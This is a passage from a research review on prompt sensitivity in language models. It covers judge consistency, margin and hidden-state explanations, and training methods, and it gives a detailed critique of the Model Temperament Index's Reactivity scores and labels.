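| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which lets a judge move between neighbouring ratings. Reducing the ratings to high and low cut the loss to 7.4 points. The loss also varied by judge, from 1.6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 14.0 for Magistral Small when judging whether a statement is true.

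Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions in JudgeSense call for the same judgement, so some of the loss could come from differences in meaning. The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers.

Smaller tests give mixed results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), changing the prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases (two judges, ten questions). However, only one of the prompts included step-by-step instructions, so they differed in more than wording. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the completeness of summaries with two prompts. In 439 of 495 cases, either both ratings matched the human score or neither did. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but two ratings that don't match the human score can still differ from each other.

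The judge's sensitivity to wording is unlikely to undermine Hua and colleagues' main result. They kept the judge's prompt fixed while changing the prompts to the tested models, so rewording the judge's instruction could not have caused or hidden differences between templates. Their judge also had a reference answer, while the judges in JudgeSense had to decide for themselves whether a statement was true. This sensitivity matters more for open-ended requests, where there is often no reference answer and a judge has to rate quality. Two studies that word the judge's instruction differently could then report different scores for the same responses.

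The judge also has to be capable enough. On ARC-Challenge, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 graded 99.1% of answers correctly, compared with 89.0% for the rules. The 0.6-billion-parameter version graded only 50.2% correctly, much worse than the rules.

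## Why do models react to changes that preserve meaning?

Rewording a prompt changes a model's answer when it shifts the relative scores of the two most likely answers by more than the gap between them. Researchers know less about why wording shifts the scores. One explanation is that small differences between prompts grow inside the model. Another is that wording carries information about which reply would fit.

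### The margin between two answers

Suppose a model is choosing between options A and B. Its *margin* in favour of A is

margin = ln [P(A) / P(B)].

Greedy decoding picks A as long as the margin is positive. If a rewording lowers the margin by more than its original size, the answer changes to B. The table shows what happens to two questions when a rewording lowers the margin by 0.5.

| Question | P(A) before | Margin before | Margin after | P(A) after | Answer |
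|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.40 | changes to B |
| Clear | 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.44 | 0.92 | stays A |

The rewording shifted both margins equally, but it changed only the answer to the close question. Another model might have a wide margin on the first question and a narrow one on the second, and the same shift would then change its answer to the second. Sensitivity therefore depends on both the model and the question. This fits the finding by Zhuo and colleagues that confident answers change less.

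Sadrieh found that the best template varies from question to question, which margins alone don't explain. A template that moved every margin towards the right answer would be the best one for every question, so the shifts, as well as the margins, must differ between questions.

A change in wording alters the model's choice between answers only if it changes their probabilities relative to each other. If a template includes an instruction to answer with a letter, it may double the probability of both "A" and "B" at the expense of words such as "The". The ratio between "A" and "B" stays the same, so the model still chooses the same letter.

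### Do small differences grow inside the model?

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* derives a limit on how far a rewording can move the probability of one answer. It treats the model as a smooth function of its hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed by a given layer. Let **h**₀ and **h**₁ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts, and let *y* be the first token of the right answer. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent, gives

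ln P(*y* | **h**₁) − ln P(*y* | **h**₀) ≈ **g** · (**h**₁ − **h**₀).

Here **g** is the gradient, which records how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The approximation assumes that the two hidden states are close together. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product of this kind is never larger than the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together, so

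|change in ln P(*y*)| ≤ ‖**g**‖ × ‖**h**₁ − **h**₀‖.

A large bound allows a large change but doesn't cause one. For example, if **g** is (0.3, 0.4) and the hidden states differ by (4, −3), the lengths of these vectors are 0.5 and 5, so the bound is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. But the actual change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

The researchers measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using ProSA's 12 templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states for equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. In an image classifier they trained, by contrast, the hidden states for pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. The researchers conclude that language models are sensitive because they spread equivalent prompts apart instead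 of clustering them.

The comparison with the image classifier is weak because the classifier's distances are between vectors rescaled to length 1. Such vectors can be at most 2 apart, so a distance of 70 must come from vectors that weren't rescaled. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them grows even when the angle doesn't. The Taylor approximation is also least reliable when the hidden states are far apart, which is where the bound is highest.

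The bound is also limited because it applies to a single token, while whether the answer flips depends on the margin between two. When the template changed, the log probabilities of right and wrong options changed by similar amounts. If they moved in the same direction, much of the change would cancel out in the margin. The researchers also found that, in most of the models, the template explained more of the variation in a token's raw score than the question did. But a template could raise the scores of all four letters without changing which is highest.

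Applying the same derivation to the margin would be more informative. To a first approximation, an answer cannot flip if its margin is larger than the length of the margin's gradient times the distance between the hidden states.

The most direct evidence comes from activation steering, which replaces the model's hidden state for one prompt at a chosen layer with its hidden state for an equivalent prompt, then lets the remaining layers finish. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the right answer originally differed by 2.49 between prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network cut the difference to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73 respectively. The other models showed the same pattern.

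This shows that the wording affects the output through the hidden state. But copying one prompt's hidden state into another's run should make the outputs more alike no matter why the states differ, so the experiment doesn't explain why equivalent prompts produce different states.

The bound also rose with PSS within each model series, but each series had only two or three models. The results on types of edit are more useful. On open-ended requests, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by spacing and punctuation errors, then paraphrases. The researchers suggest that typos change how the text splits into tokens the most, while their paraphrases leave most tokens unchanged. This fits the results from Brittlebench, where word errors lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did.

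### Wording as evidence about the task

Language models learn by predicting how texts continue, and the wording of a question is often a clue to the reply that follows. For example, a formal exam question may get a short answer, while an anxious forum post may get a longer, gentler one. A model that predicts text well should therefore use wording as evidence about the task, the speaker and the expected reply.

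This can flip an answer when a task has more than one reasonable reading. Suppose a model has to say whether one sentence follows from another, and the second is probable but not certain given the first. On a strict reading of "follows", the model would say yes with probability 0.1, and on a loose reading with probability 0.8. If one wording makes the strict reading 70% likely, the probability of "yes" is

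0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31.

If another wording makes the strict reading only 40% likely, the probability is 0.52, and the answer changes. Neither answer is unreasonable, because the instruction didn't settle which reading was intended.

Kim and colleagues develop the part of this account about the task and the expected reply. They borrow three ideas from cognitive semantics, which studies how language shapes interpretation. A *frame* sets the criterion for a judgement, *salience* determines which information stands out, and *construal* determines what kind of problem the task seems to be. They test each idea on three small models by changing one instruction while keeping the input and output format fixed.

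To test frames, they gave the models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). One instruction was balanced, and three others each emphasized one of these answers. For each answer, the table shows the share of pairs where it was correct and the models chose it, first with the balanced instruction and then with the one that emphasized that answer.

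| Model | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 92% → 99% | 29% → 45% | 22% → 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% → 88% | 81% → 97% | 89% → 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% → 89% | 19% → 45% | 77% → 96% |

The share moved in the expected direction in eight of the nine cases, which would be surprising if wording only added random noise. Emphasizing contradiction in the instruction raised Mistral's accuracy from 62% to 71%. When the instruction emphasized uncertainty, however, Qwen found more of the neutral pairs but missed so many contradictions that its overall accuracy fell from 86% to 75%.

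The other two experiments gave weaker results. Asking models to identify the evidence before judging a claim slightly improved Mistral's choice of evidence and slightly worsened Qwen's. On questions that require several facts, describing the task as a comparison or as a search for a linking fact changed the combined score for answers and supporting facts by less than 4 points.

The instructions in these experiments differed in content, so the results don't show that the account explains prompt sensitivity in the sense used here. "Focus on whether the premise contains information that makes the hypothesis false" asks for something different from an even-handed instruction, so a model that changes its answer is partly following the instruction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that future work needs several paraphrases of each instruction to separate the effect of its meaning from the effect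 of its exact words. If the account also holds for paraphrases, answers should vary little among paraphrases of the same instruction and shift in a consistent direction between instructions.

The account fits Zhuo and colleagues' finding that worked examples reduce sensitivity, since a model given an example has less to infer from the wording. It explains the effects of purely typographical changes less well. For example, the question marks that sharply lowered GPT-4o's score in Su and colleagues' tests could hardly have carried any information about the answers.

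The two accounts are compatible. Differences between hidden states might carry useful information about the expected reply in some cases and irrelevant details in others, and the Taylor expansion doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### Predicting failures from the prompt

If bad prompts shared some visible flaw, a program could learn to recognize them before anyone ran the model. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset, PromptSET, to test this. The researchers took 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. They had LLaMA 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo generate nine variations of each question, then recorded which of the resulting prompts each model answered correctly.

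They then tried to predict the outcome from the prompt's text alone. On TriviaQA, the best method, a trained text classifier, was about 66% accurate. The published figures imply that the models answered 45–48% of the prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been 52–55% accurate. Measures of how specific a question's words are did no better than this baseline.

Asking the models to assess themselves also worked poorly. LLaMA predicted success on about 97% of the TriviaQA prompts, roughly twice the share that either model answered correctly.

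The HotpotQA results show why accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well a method predicts a prompt's success. The models answered only about 11% of those prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right 89% of the time, compared with 71% for the best method in the study. That method still had some predictive value, since 22% of the prompts it marked as likely successes did succeed, about twice the base rate.

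A program can accurately predict whether a model will answer correctly without having learned anything about sensitivity. If a question is so hard that the model fails on all ten wordings, the program can predict every outcome by recognizing the question. A better test would be to predict which wordings of the *same* question succeed. The margin argument suggests that this is difficult from the text alone, because the outcome also depends on how narrowly that particular model favors one answer over another. Cao and colleagues' failure to predict bad wordings is consistent with this.

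Some of the variations also change what the question asks. One variation in the dataset replaces "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" with a question about the "geographical location" where they meet. The expected answer is Khartoum in both cases, but a reply describing the junction of the rivers would be a reasonable response to the second. Razavi and colleagues found that models were more likely to answer correctly when a variation was closer to the original, and they suggest that the models may have seen the originals in training. Another possible reason is that less similar variations changed the meaning more.

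### Training models to ignore wording

Sadrieh tested whether training can make a model's answers depend less on the template. A common approach is to train on each question in several templates with the same target answer. For each template, training computes a gradient, which indicates how to adjust each parameter to make the target answer more probable. Training usually updates the model with the average of these gradients, but they often conflict. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two templates called for opposite adjustments to 57% of the parameters, and averaging lost about a fifth of the gradients' size.

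One of the proposed methods, Prompt-TIES, combines the gradients in three steps:

- It sets the smallest 20% of the values in each template's gradient to zero.
- For each parameter, it chooses the direction, up or down, with the larger total across templates.
- It averages only the values that point in that direction.

If three templates give values of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2 for a parameter, the ordinary average is 0.3, while Prompt-TIES gives 0.55. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops random values instead of the smallest ones.

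Sadrieh trained four models on up to 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks. The main measure was the variance of each question's score across templates, averaged over the questions that the model could solve with at least one template. Both methods roughly halved this variance in the two smallest models, to about 0.06. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, a variance of 0.06 corresponds to a PSS of about 0.13 on these questions with ten templates.

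Despite the gains, Llama-3.2-1B ended up less accurate than with some simpler training methods, although Qwen3-0.6B did not. The two models with 8 billion parameters showed no such gains. They were already steadier, and their training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which Sadrieh suggests don't combine well in this way. The gap between the best and worst templates also remained large, at 34–57% of the average score depending on the model.

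Training can also make answers consistently wrong. Sadrieh examined the six questions from one dataset on which Llama-3.2-1B's answers varied most after ordinary training on many templates. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of the questions, but one of those four answers was wrong. This selection also favours Prompt-TIES, because answers to some of the questions would probably have varied less in any second model.

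The variance measure doesn't penalize this kind of failure. Suppose a model solves one question with every template and another with half of them. Their variances are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. If training makes the model fail the second question with every template, that question no longer counts as solvable and is left out of the average, which falls to 0. The score is now perfect, although the model is less useful. Researchers should therefore report the number of solvable questions alongside the variance.

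Other training methods were less reliable. One penalizes a model when its output probabilities differ between templates. It did best on Llama-3.1-8B but had the highest variance of any method on both Qwen models. Another, CoIN, trains a model to produce similar hidden states for different wordings of the same question. Simply training on many templates matched or beat it. This is only weak evidence against the idea that spreading hidden states cause sensitivity, because CoIN aligned the hidden states at the end of the answer, not at the end of the prompt.

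### What would successful training show about the cause?

If training removed most prompt sensitivity without lowering accuracy, it would show that the way these models are built does not make the sensitivity inevitable. The halved variance in the two small models is some evidence of this, especially since the test tasks were new. It also suggests that a lack of clustering, if it matters, depends on training as well as architecture.

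When every template has the same target answer, training teaches the model that the template carries no information about the answer. This should reduce sensitivity whether the model had been reacting to irrelevant details or using clues that are informative in ordinary text, so successful training would not show that the original reaction was a defect.

Researchers could tell these apart by testing the trained model on pairs of prompts where a small change in wording should change the reply, such as asking for a city or for a geographical location. If the model ignored harmless rewording but still responded to these changes, training would have taught it to distinguish the two kinds of change. If it ignored both, training would have removed its useful sensitivity to meaning along with the unwanted variation.

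They would also need to compare the probabilities of the leading answers across templates, before and after training, to tell why the answers became steadier. Training could reduce the shift that a rewording causes, or it could make the model more confident, so that the same shift no longer flips the answer. In the earlier example, raising the close question's margin from 0.08 to 1 would stop the flip, even though the rewording would still move the margin by 0.5.

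## What is the case for calling reactivity a trait?

Jihoon Jeong, a physician and researcher at the Daegu Gyeongbuk Institute of Science and Technology, argues that language models differ in temperament and that prompt sensitivity is part of it. Jeong's Model Temperament Index (MTI), from April 2026, scores models on four axes. The axis closest to prompt sensitivity is *Reactivity*, how much a model's output varies when conditions change but the task stays the same. Jeong calls models that vary a lot *Fluid* and models that vary little *Anchored*.

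### The argument

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Models of similar ability differ in how much a change of conditions moves their output.
2. Training creates these differences, so they belong to the model and not to a particular prompt.
3. Neither high nor low Reactivity is better in every setting.
4. Nobody can call a model's variation abnormal without first knowing how much variation is normal.

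Jeong concludes that Reactivity is a trait, and that it becomes a disorder only under further conditions, such as causing harm.

The first premise has good support from outside the MTI. For example, the two gpt-oss models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested were almost equally accurate on BoolQ but differed widely in robustness.

Qin and colleagues found that instruction tuning usually lowers sensitivity, which supports the second premise. But Chatterjee and colleagues got mixed results, which suggest that training can lower one kind of sensitivity and raise another.

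The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because a lasting characteristic on which people differ can still be a defect, as short-sightedness is. Showing that models differ in a lasting way would therefore not show that Reactivity is harmless. Jeong treats the two poles as equals because a Fluid model adapts quickly to a new context but may be unstable, while an Anchored model is consistent but may fail to adapt when it should.

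This is plausible, but it is a design assumption of the MTI, not a result. Jeong compares the index to the Myers–Briggs personality test, in which no type is better than another, and leaves the link between a model's profile and its performance on real tasks to future work. Neutrality is also harder to accept for some axes than others. The poles of the Resilience axis are *Tough* and *Brittle*, and a Brittle model's performance drops sharply under stress. It isn't obvious where that would be an advantage.

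The fourth premise rests on a comparison with medicine, where doctors can't diagnose high blood pressure without knowing what normal blood pressure is. But doctors don't need a normal range for every disease. Tooth decay is very common and still a disease, because it destroys teeth. If a model answers a multiplication problem correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, the second answer is a mistake no matter how often other models make it. The premise is much stronger for open-ended requests, where there is no correct answer to check the responses against.

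### How a disorder became a trait

The fourth premise came from a diagnosis that Jeong (2026) withdrew. *Model Medicine* describes a simulated economy called Agora-12, in which models trade, negotiate and form alliances to survive. The experiments used Mistral 7B, EXAONE 3.5, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, and covered 720 agents and 24,923 decisions.

In Agora-12, Mistral's results depended heavily on its assigned persona. It survived 95% of the time as a "Citizen" but 15% as a "Merchant", and it produced more and more elaborate speech when resources ran low. Jeong first classified this pattern as a disorder, then reclassified it as a trait with a note about its vulnerabilities. Agora-12 put models under extreme pressure, so it could show how Mistral behaves under stress but not whether it malfunctions in normal use. Similarly, a cardiologist doesn't diagnose heart disease solely from an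 irregular heartbeat on a treadmill test, because the patient's heart may work well in ordinary life.

This reasoning is sound, and it applies to many benchmark results. A prompt full of typos or stray symbols can reveal a weakness that few users would trigger. However, the reasoning only justifies waiting before calling Mistral's sensitivity a defect. Tests could still show that the sensitivity is harmful in ordinary use.

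One of the figures behind the diagnosis is also doubtful. Jeong defines a Persona Sensitivity Index as the difference between a model's best and worst survival rates, but gives Mistral a score of 950. A difference between two survival rates cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so the score must come from a different formula.

*Model Medicine* gives two lists of conditions for calling a trait a disorder. One requires the pattern to impair the model's functioning, persist outside the situation that triggered it, continue after the stress ends, and depart from the model's own baseline. The other requires it to appear in many contexts, resist adjustment to the situation, reduce task performance, and harm users or other systems.

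The lists can lead to different verdicts. A model that has given dangerously inconsistent medical advice since its release could meet all the conditions on the second list, but it could not have a disorder under the first because it has never departed from its own baseline. The first list also fits poorly with the fourth premise, in which Jeong argues that diagnosis requires a normal range across many models. The list explicitly compares a model with itself, not with a population.

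In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) assigns defects and traits to separate projects. M-CARE is a format for case reports about what has gone wrong with a model, and the paper includes 20 such cases. The MTI is meant to describe what a model is like when nothing has gone wrong.

### What the MTI borrows from psychology

The MTI cites research on temperament in children. In *Temperament and Development* (1977), the psychiatrists Alexander Thomas and Stella Chess argued that how well a child develops depends partly on the fit between the child's temperament and the demands of the surroundings. A very active child might struggle in one classroom and do well in another. Their argument is close to Jeong's third premise.

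The name of the axis also has a precedent in psychology. Mary Rothbart, whom Jeong also cites, describes temperament as individual differences in reactivity and self-regulation. Reactivity is how readily a child's emotions, movements and attention respond to change, and self-regulation is how the child controls those responses.

The MTI has no direct counterpart to self-regulation. A model that changes its answer for a good reason and a model that changes it for no reason can get the same Reactivity score. Jeong had already noticed a version of this problem in a model that made identical predictions in 30 trials with altered input. This first looked like robustness, but giving the same answer is rigid if the alteration contains new information that should change it.

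Jeong therefore proposed splitting Reactivity into stability (keeping an answer that should stay the same) and flexibility (updating an answer that should change). A model could be adaptive (high on both), rigid (stable but not flexible), volatile (flexible but not stable) or erratic (low on both). This split would fit the argument well because it would distinguish useful reactions from useless ones. The scores in the April paper instead divide Reactivity into changes in keywords and changes in length.

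### Core and Shell

To claim that Reactivity belongs to a model, Jeong needs a way to separate the model from its circumstances. *Model Medicine* calls the trained weights the *Core* and compares them to DNA. Everything else that affects how the model runs is part of the *Shell*:

- The Hardware Shell is the equipment and software that run the model.
- The Hard Shell is the explicit instructions, including the system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation).
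- The Soft Shell is the surroundings, such as the conversation so far, the available tools and any stored memories.

An agent is a Core together with its Shell. The same Core can behave differently in different Shells, much as people with the same genes can turn out differently.

Agora-12 provides some evidence for this. Jeong analysed survival rates by model and by the language of the simulation. The choice of model had a significant effect (*p* = 0.00005), but language on its own did not (*p* = 0.235). Changing the language affected some models more than others, as the first premise predicts, but this interaction was only just significant (*p* = 0.039). Jeong treats Agora-12 as a source of hypotheses and not as a validation of the MTI, which seems right for a result this close to the usual cutoff.

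The influence of the Shell also varies by task. Jeong measured how far instructions could override a model's default cooperation in five games. The index of this effect was 0.75 in a game about trust, 0.65 in poker and only 0.10 in chess. A chess player has to respond to the position on the board, so the instructions may matter less.

The MTI study tested each model in only one Shell, with a temperature of 0 and that model's default system prompt. Default prompts can differ between models, so a difference in Reactivity could come from the prompts as well as the weights. Jeong lists the single Shell as a limitation and plans an experiment that combines several Cores with several Shells. Until then, the MTI scores apply to the ten agents tested, and it is unclear how much of each score comes from the Core.

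### Keeping Reactivity apart from the other axes

Many things can change a model's output, so the MTI needs rules about which changes count as Reactivity. Jeong separates Reactivity from *Compliance* by whether the prompt contains an instruction, and from *Resilience* by whether the change is stressful.

| Axis | What the test changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | Neutral conditions, with no added instruction | How much the response varies |
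| Compliance | Explicit instructions, or pressure to agree | Whether the model follows them or gives in |
| Resilience | Overload, contradictory information or false premises | How much of its normal quality the model keeps |
| Sociality | Emotional context, with no request for empathy | How much of the response concerns people and relationships |

One Reactivity test words the same request in two ways. The first version asks for the most effective strategies for reducing employee turnover at a mid-sized company, and the second asks how such an organization might best keep its staff from leaving. In one Compliance test, the user asks whether remote work is more productive than office work and then disagrees with the model over five turns, starting with polite doubt and ending with a claim that the model doesn't understand the subject. The main Compliance score is the *flip rate*, the share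 of such conversations in which the model reverses its opinion at least once. One Resilience test falsely states that Seoul is no longer South Korea's capital and asks for an economic analysis of the move.

These rules work well for the clearest cases. They also improve on the definition in *Model Medicine*, which counted the effect of assigning a role as Reactivity. A role is an instruction, so a model that reacted to one would have scored high on both Reactivity and Compliance.

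Other cases are harder to separate. One Reactivity test describes a choice in terms of losses instead of gains, but the loss wording may not be neutral. Telling a model that someone is observing it could work as a hint to behave more carefully. The line between Reactivity and Sociality is also less clear than Jeong intends. Reactivity is meant to measure change and Sociality a level, but the first Sociality score is the *increase* in words about feelings and relationships when the prompt adds an emotional context, so it measures change too.

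### The test

In the Reactivity test, Jeong varied the wording of the request, the setting, the framing and the presence of an observer. Only the change in wording is a paraphrase, and the other changes add context. The published profiles combine all four, so they don't show how much of a model's score comes from rewording alone.

Jeong tested ten open models from eight organizations, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight were ordinary instruction-tuned models, one was a reasoning model, and one was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong ran them locally at temperature 0, with about 193 runs per model across all four axes. Programs did all the scoring, with no human graders or separate LLM judge.

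Faghih and colleagues found that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical responses. In a long response, one different word near the start can change everything after it, so small gaps between models would be easier to interpret if each prompt were run several times.

The published Reactivity scores range from 0.11 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.56 for the base version of Llama 3.1. According to the stated cutoffs, a model is Fluid above 0.30, Anchored below 0.20 and Mixed in between.

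### Which measure produced the scores?

The MTI paper describes the Reactivity score in two ways, and neither matches the published numbers. A table of scoring methods lists the primary measure as self-rated similarity, in which the model rates from 1 to 7 how similar its own responses to two versions of a task are. Appendix B, which sets out the scoring rules, instead defines the score as the average of two differences that a program can calculate from the text.

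The first is a keyword difference, which falls as two responses share more of their keywords. The second is a length difference. If the responses have lengths *L*₁ and *L*₂, then

length difference = |*L*₁ − *L*₂| / max(*L*₁, *L*₂).

For example, responses of 300 and 210 words have a length difference of 90/300 = 0.30.

Appendix C gives both components for every model, so readers can check the scores. The table compares the published score with the average specified in Appendix B.

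| Model | Keyword difference | Length difference | Published score and label | Average of the two | Label from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.347 | 0.564 | 0.56, Fluid | 0.46 | Fluid |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 0.147 | 0.444 | 0.44, Fluid | 0.30 | Mixed |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.107 | 0.407 | 0.41, Fluid | 0.26 | Mixed |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 0.107 | 0.385 | 0.39, Fluid | 0.25 | Mixed |
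| Mistral 7B | 0.120 | 0.353 | 0.35, Fluid | 0.24 | Mixed |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.160 | 0.295 | 0.30, Fluid | 0.23 | Mixed |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.107 | 0.225 | 0.22, Anchored | 0.17 | Anchored |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.027 | 0.201 | 0.20, Anchored | 0.11 | Anchored |
| Llama 3.1 8B (tuned) | 0.107 | 0.158 | 0.16, Anchored | 0.13 | Anchored |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.067 | 0.114 | 0.11, Anchored | 0.09 | Anchored |

All ten published scores equal the length difference, rounded to two decimals, and don't include the keyword difference. Under the rule in Appendix B, only the base model stays above the 0.30 cutoff, so five of the six Fluid models become Mixed. One of the five, Phi-4-mini, falls just below the cutoff before rounding.

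The published scores therefore show how much the length of a response changes. Phi-4-mini's score means that the shorter of two responses was, on average, 56% as long as the longer one. This difference in behaviour is real and matters to a developer with limited screen space, but it is a poor guide to whether the content changed. A model would score 0 if it recommended higher pay in one response and stricter contracts in another of the same length, and it would score high if it gave the same advice once as a short list and once in full paragraphs.

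The keyword difference seems to be a rough measure of content. All ten values are multiples of 1/75, and four models have exactly the same value, 0.107. This suggests that the program counted a small set of listed keywords rather than all the content words that two responses share. Leaving this component out may have lost little information, but it leaves the study without a good measure of changes in meaning.

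### Can models rate their own consistency?

Jeong reports that the self-ratings correlated at 0.971 with an "accuracy delta" from the Reactivity tasks, and takes this as evidence that the ratings track real variation. However, the scoring rules define only keyword and length differences for Reactivity, not an accuracy delta, so it is unclear what the ratings were correlated with.

Self-ratings also fit poorly with Jeong's main reason for building the MTI, which was to measure what models do instead of what they report about themselves. Other studies give reason to be cautious about self-reports. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their choices in concrete scenarios. The two differed by 22.7 percentage points on average, and by at least 40 points in a fifth of the comparisons. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior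 Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after collecting 2,500 responses to tasks designed to bring out particular behaviours.

These results don't transfer directly to the MTI. On a questionnaire, a model describes its general tendencies, while in the MTI it compares two responses it has already written, which may be easier. The bigger concern is that weaker models may rate similarity less accurately, in which case their Reactivity scores would partly reflect how well they judge it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a very small model was a poor judge of whether two answers matched, and the MTI sample includes a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

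Asking a model to describe itself can also change what it does next. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), three models behaved in nearly opposite ways on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) depending on whether they had described themselves earlier in the same conversation. Collecting self-descriptions in a separate session, after all the responses are complete, would avoid this problem.

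### Labels that break the cutoffs

The MTI gives each model a four-character code, with a letter for each axis, or a dash if the model is Mixed on that axis. SmolLM2 and Mistral both have the code FGST, which stands for Fluid, Guided (high Compliance), Solitary (low Sociality) and Tough.

Based on the published scores and stated cutoffs, five of the ten codes contain a letter that should be a dash. On Reactivity, Gemma 2 (0.22) and Qwen3 (0.201) are labeled Anchored, but their scores are Mixed. SmolLM2 is labeled Fluid, but its unrounded score of 0.295 is also Mixed. On Sociality, Mistral and Phi-4-mini are labeled Solitary but have Mixed scores.

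Jeong describes the cutoffs as provisional because they come from the same ten models that they classify. A few borderline labels matter more because Jeong uses the codes as evidence, not just the scores. Jeong argues that temperament doesn't depend on size, since SmolLM2 and Mistral share a code although Mistral has about four times as many parameters. But with the stated cutoffs, SmolLM2 becomes –GST and Mistral becomes FG–T, so the codes differ. The paper also counts eight distinct codes among the ten models, while its table contains nine.

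### What survives the correction?

When the score includes keywords as well as length, only Qwen3 and the tuned Llama 3.1 trade places in the order of the models. Both versions therefore give much the same ranking of which models vary most, at least as far as length and keywords can show it. But the description of the group changes. One version has six Fluid and four Anchored models, which look like two distinct types. The other has one Fluid, five Mixed and four Anchored models, which look more like a continuous range with the base model at one end.

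The correlations between the axes also remain low. For the nine models other than the base version of Llama, Jeong calculates that Reactivity correlates at 0.37 with Compliance, −0.18 with Sociality and −0.41 with Resilience. Recalculating with the average from Appendix B gives correlations no larger than 0.35 in either direction.

The positive sign of the published correlation with Compliance is misleading, however. The flip rates in the paper's own table give −0.37, which suggests that models that give in to pressure are less reactive. The other two correlations for Compliance also have reversed signs, though all three sizes are correct, so Jeong probably reversed the Compliance scale before calculating them.

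Jeong interprets the low correlations as evidence that the axes measure different things. If Reactivity were only another name for fragility, it should correlate strongly with Resilience. This is a sensible test, but nine models are too few for a convincing result. A measured correlation of −0.41 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.84 to 0.35. Jeong acknowledges that none of the correlations is statistically significant and treats them as estimates for later studies to check.

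Noise in the scores would also lower the correlations. Nine random numbers would usually correlate only modestly with Compliance, Sociality and Resilience, but they would not measure a separate dimension of temperament. Independence between axes is informative only after someone shows that repeating the test gives similar scores.

The claim about size has the same weakness. Jeong takes the lack of a relationship between Reactivity and parameter count as evidence that the MTI measures disposition and not ability. But the correlation of about −0.07 comes from nine tuned models, and its plausible range is −0.7 to 0.6. In a study of 50 models, Qin and colleagues found that larger models within a series were less sensitive, and the MTI sample is too small to contradict that.

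### One model before and after tuning

The MTI's only direct evidence that training shapes Reactivity comes from one pair of models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.56 and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.16. With the average from Appendix B, the scores are 0.46 and 0.13, so the gap appears with either measure.

| Axis | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Compliance (flip rate) | 0.00 | 0.50 |
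| Sociality | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Resilience | 0.54 | 0.95 |

Jeong argues that tuning reshapes temperament selectively, since it changed three axes a lot and Sociality hardly at all. Jeong calls the Sociality result only a hypothesis because it comes from one pair.

The large drop in Reactivity is more convincing, particularly alongside Qin and colleagues' results. But part of the drop may reflect how base models write. A base model has learned to continue text rather than to answer a question and stop, so its output length can vary for reasons that have little to do with the prompt's wording. Jeong also had to reformat the prompts for the base model, because it has no chat interface.

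This pair also fits the view that sensitivity is a defect. Under an overload of information, the base model kept 17% of its normal quality and the tuned version kept 94%. Tuning made the model both steadier and better at the task, as one would expect if training had removed a fault. To favour the trait view, a study would need tuned models that perform equally well but differ in Reactivity. The other tuned models in the sample range from 0.11 to 0.44 in Reactivity, but this study doesn't match them on ability. It checks that a model can do a task before scoring its disposition, which rules out complete failure but not differences in skill.

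### Links to behaviour outside the test

If Reactivity is a trait, it should help predict what a model does elsewhere. Jeong compares the MTI profiles of four models with their behaviour in games and counts all four as matches. Qwen3, for example, has an Anchored profile and played a stable, survival-oriented game of poker.

This is weak evidence because Jeong made the comparisons after seeing both sets of results. With four letters to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits a model's style of play. Llama 3.1 counts as a match because its behaviour was "average", which few results could have contradicted. Jeong describes the evidence as narrative in the limitations, but states in the conclusion that MTI profiles predict behaviour in other tasks.

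Agora-12 allows a comparison that Jeong did not choose for this purpose, and it gives less support for calling reactivity a trait. In *Model Medicine*, Mistral is the model most sensitive to its environment and EXAONE has low sensitivity. In the MTI, however, EXAONE scores 0.39 on Reactivity and Mistral 0.35. The two studies changed different conditions and measured different outcomes, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a prediction based on Agora-12 of which model would score higher on Reactivity would have been wrong.

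### Can others check the results?

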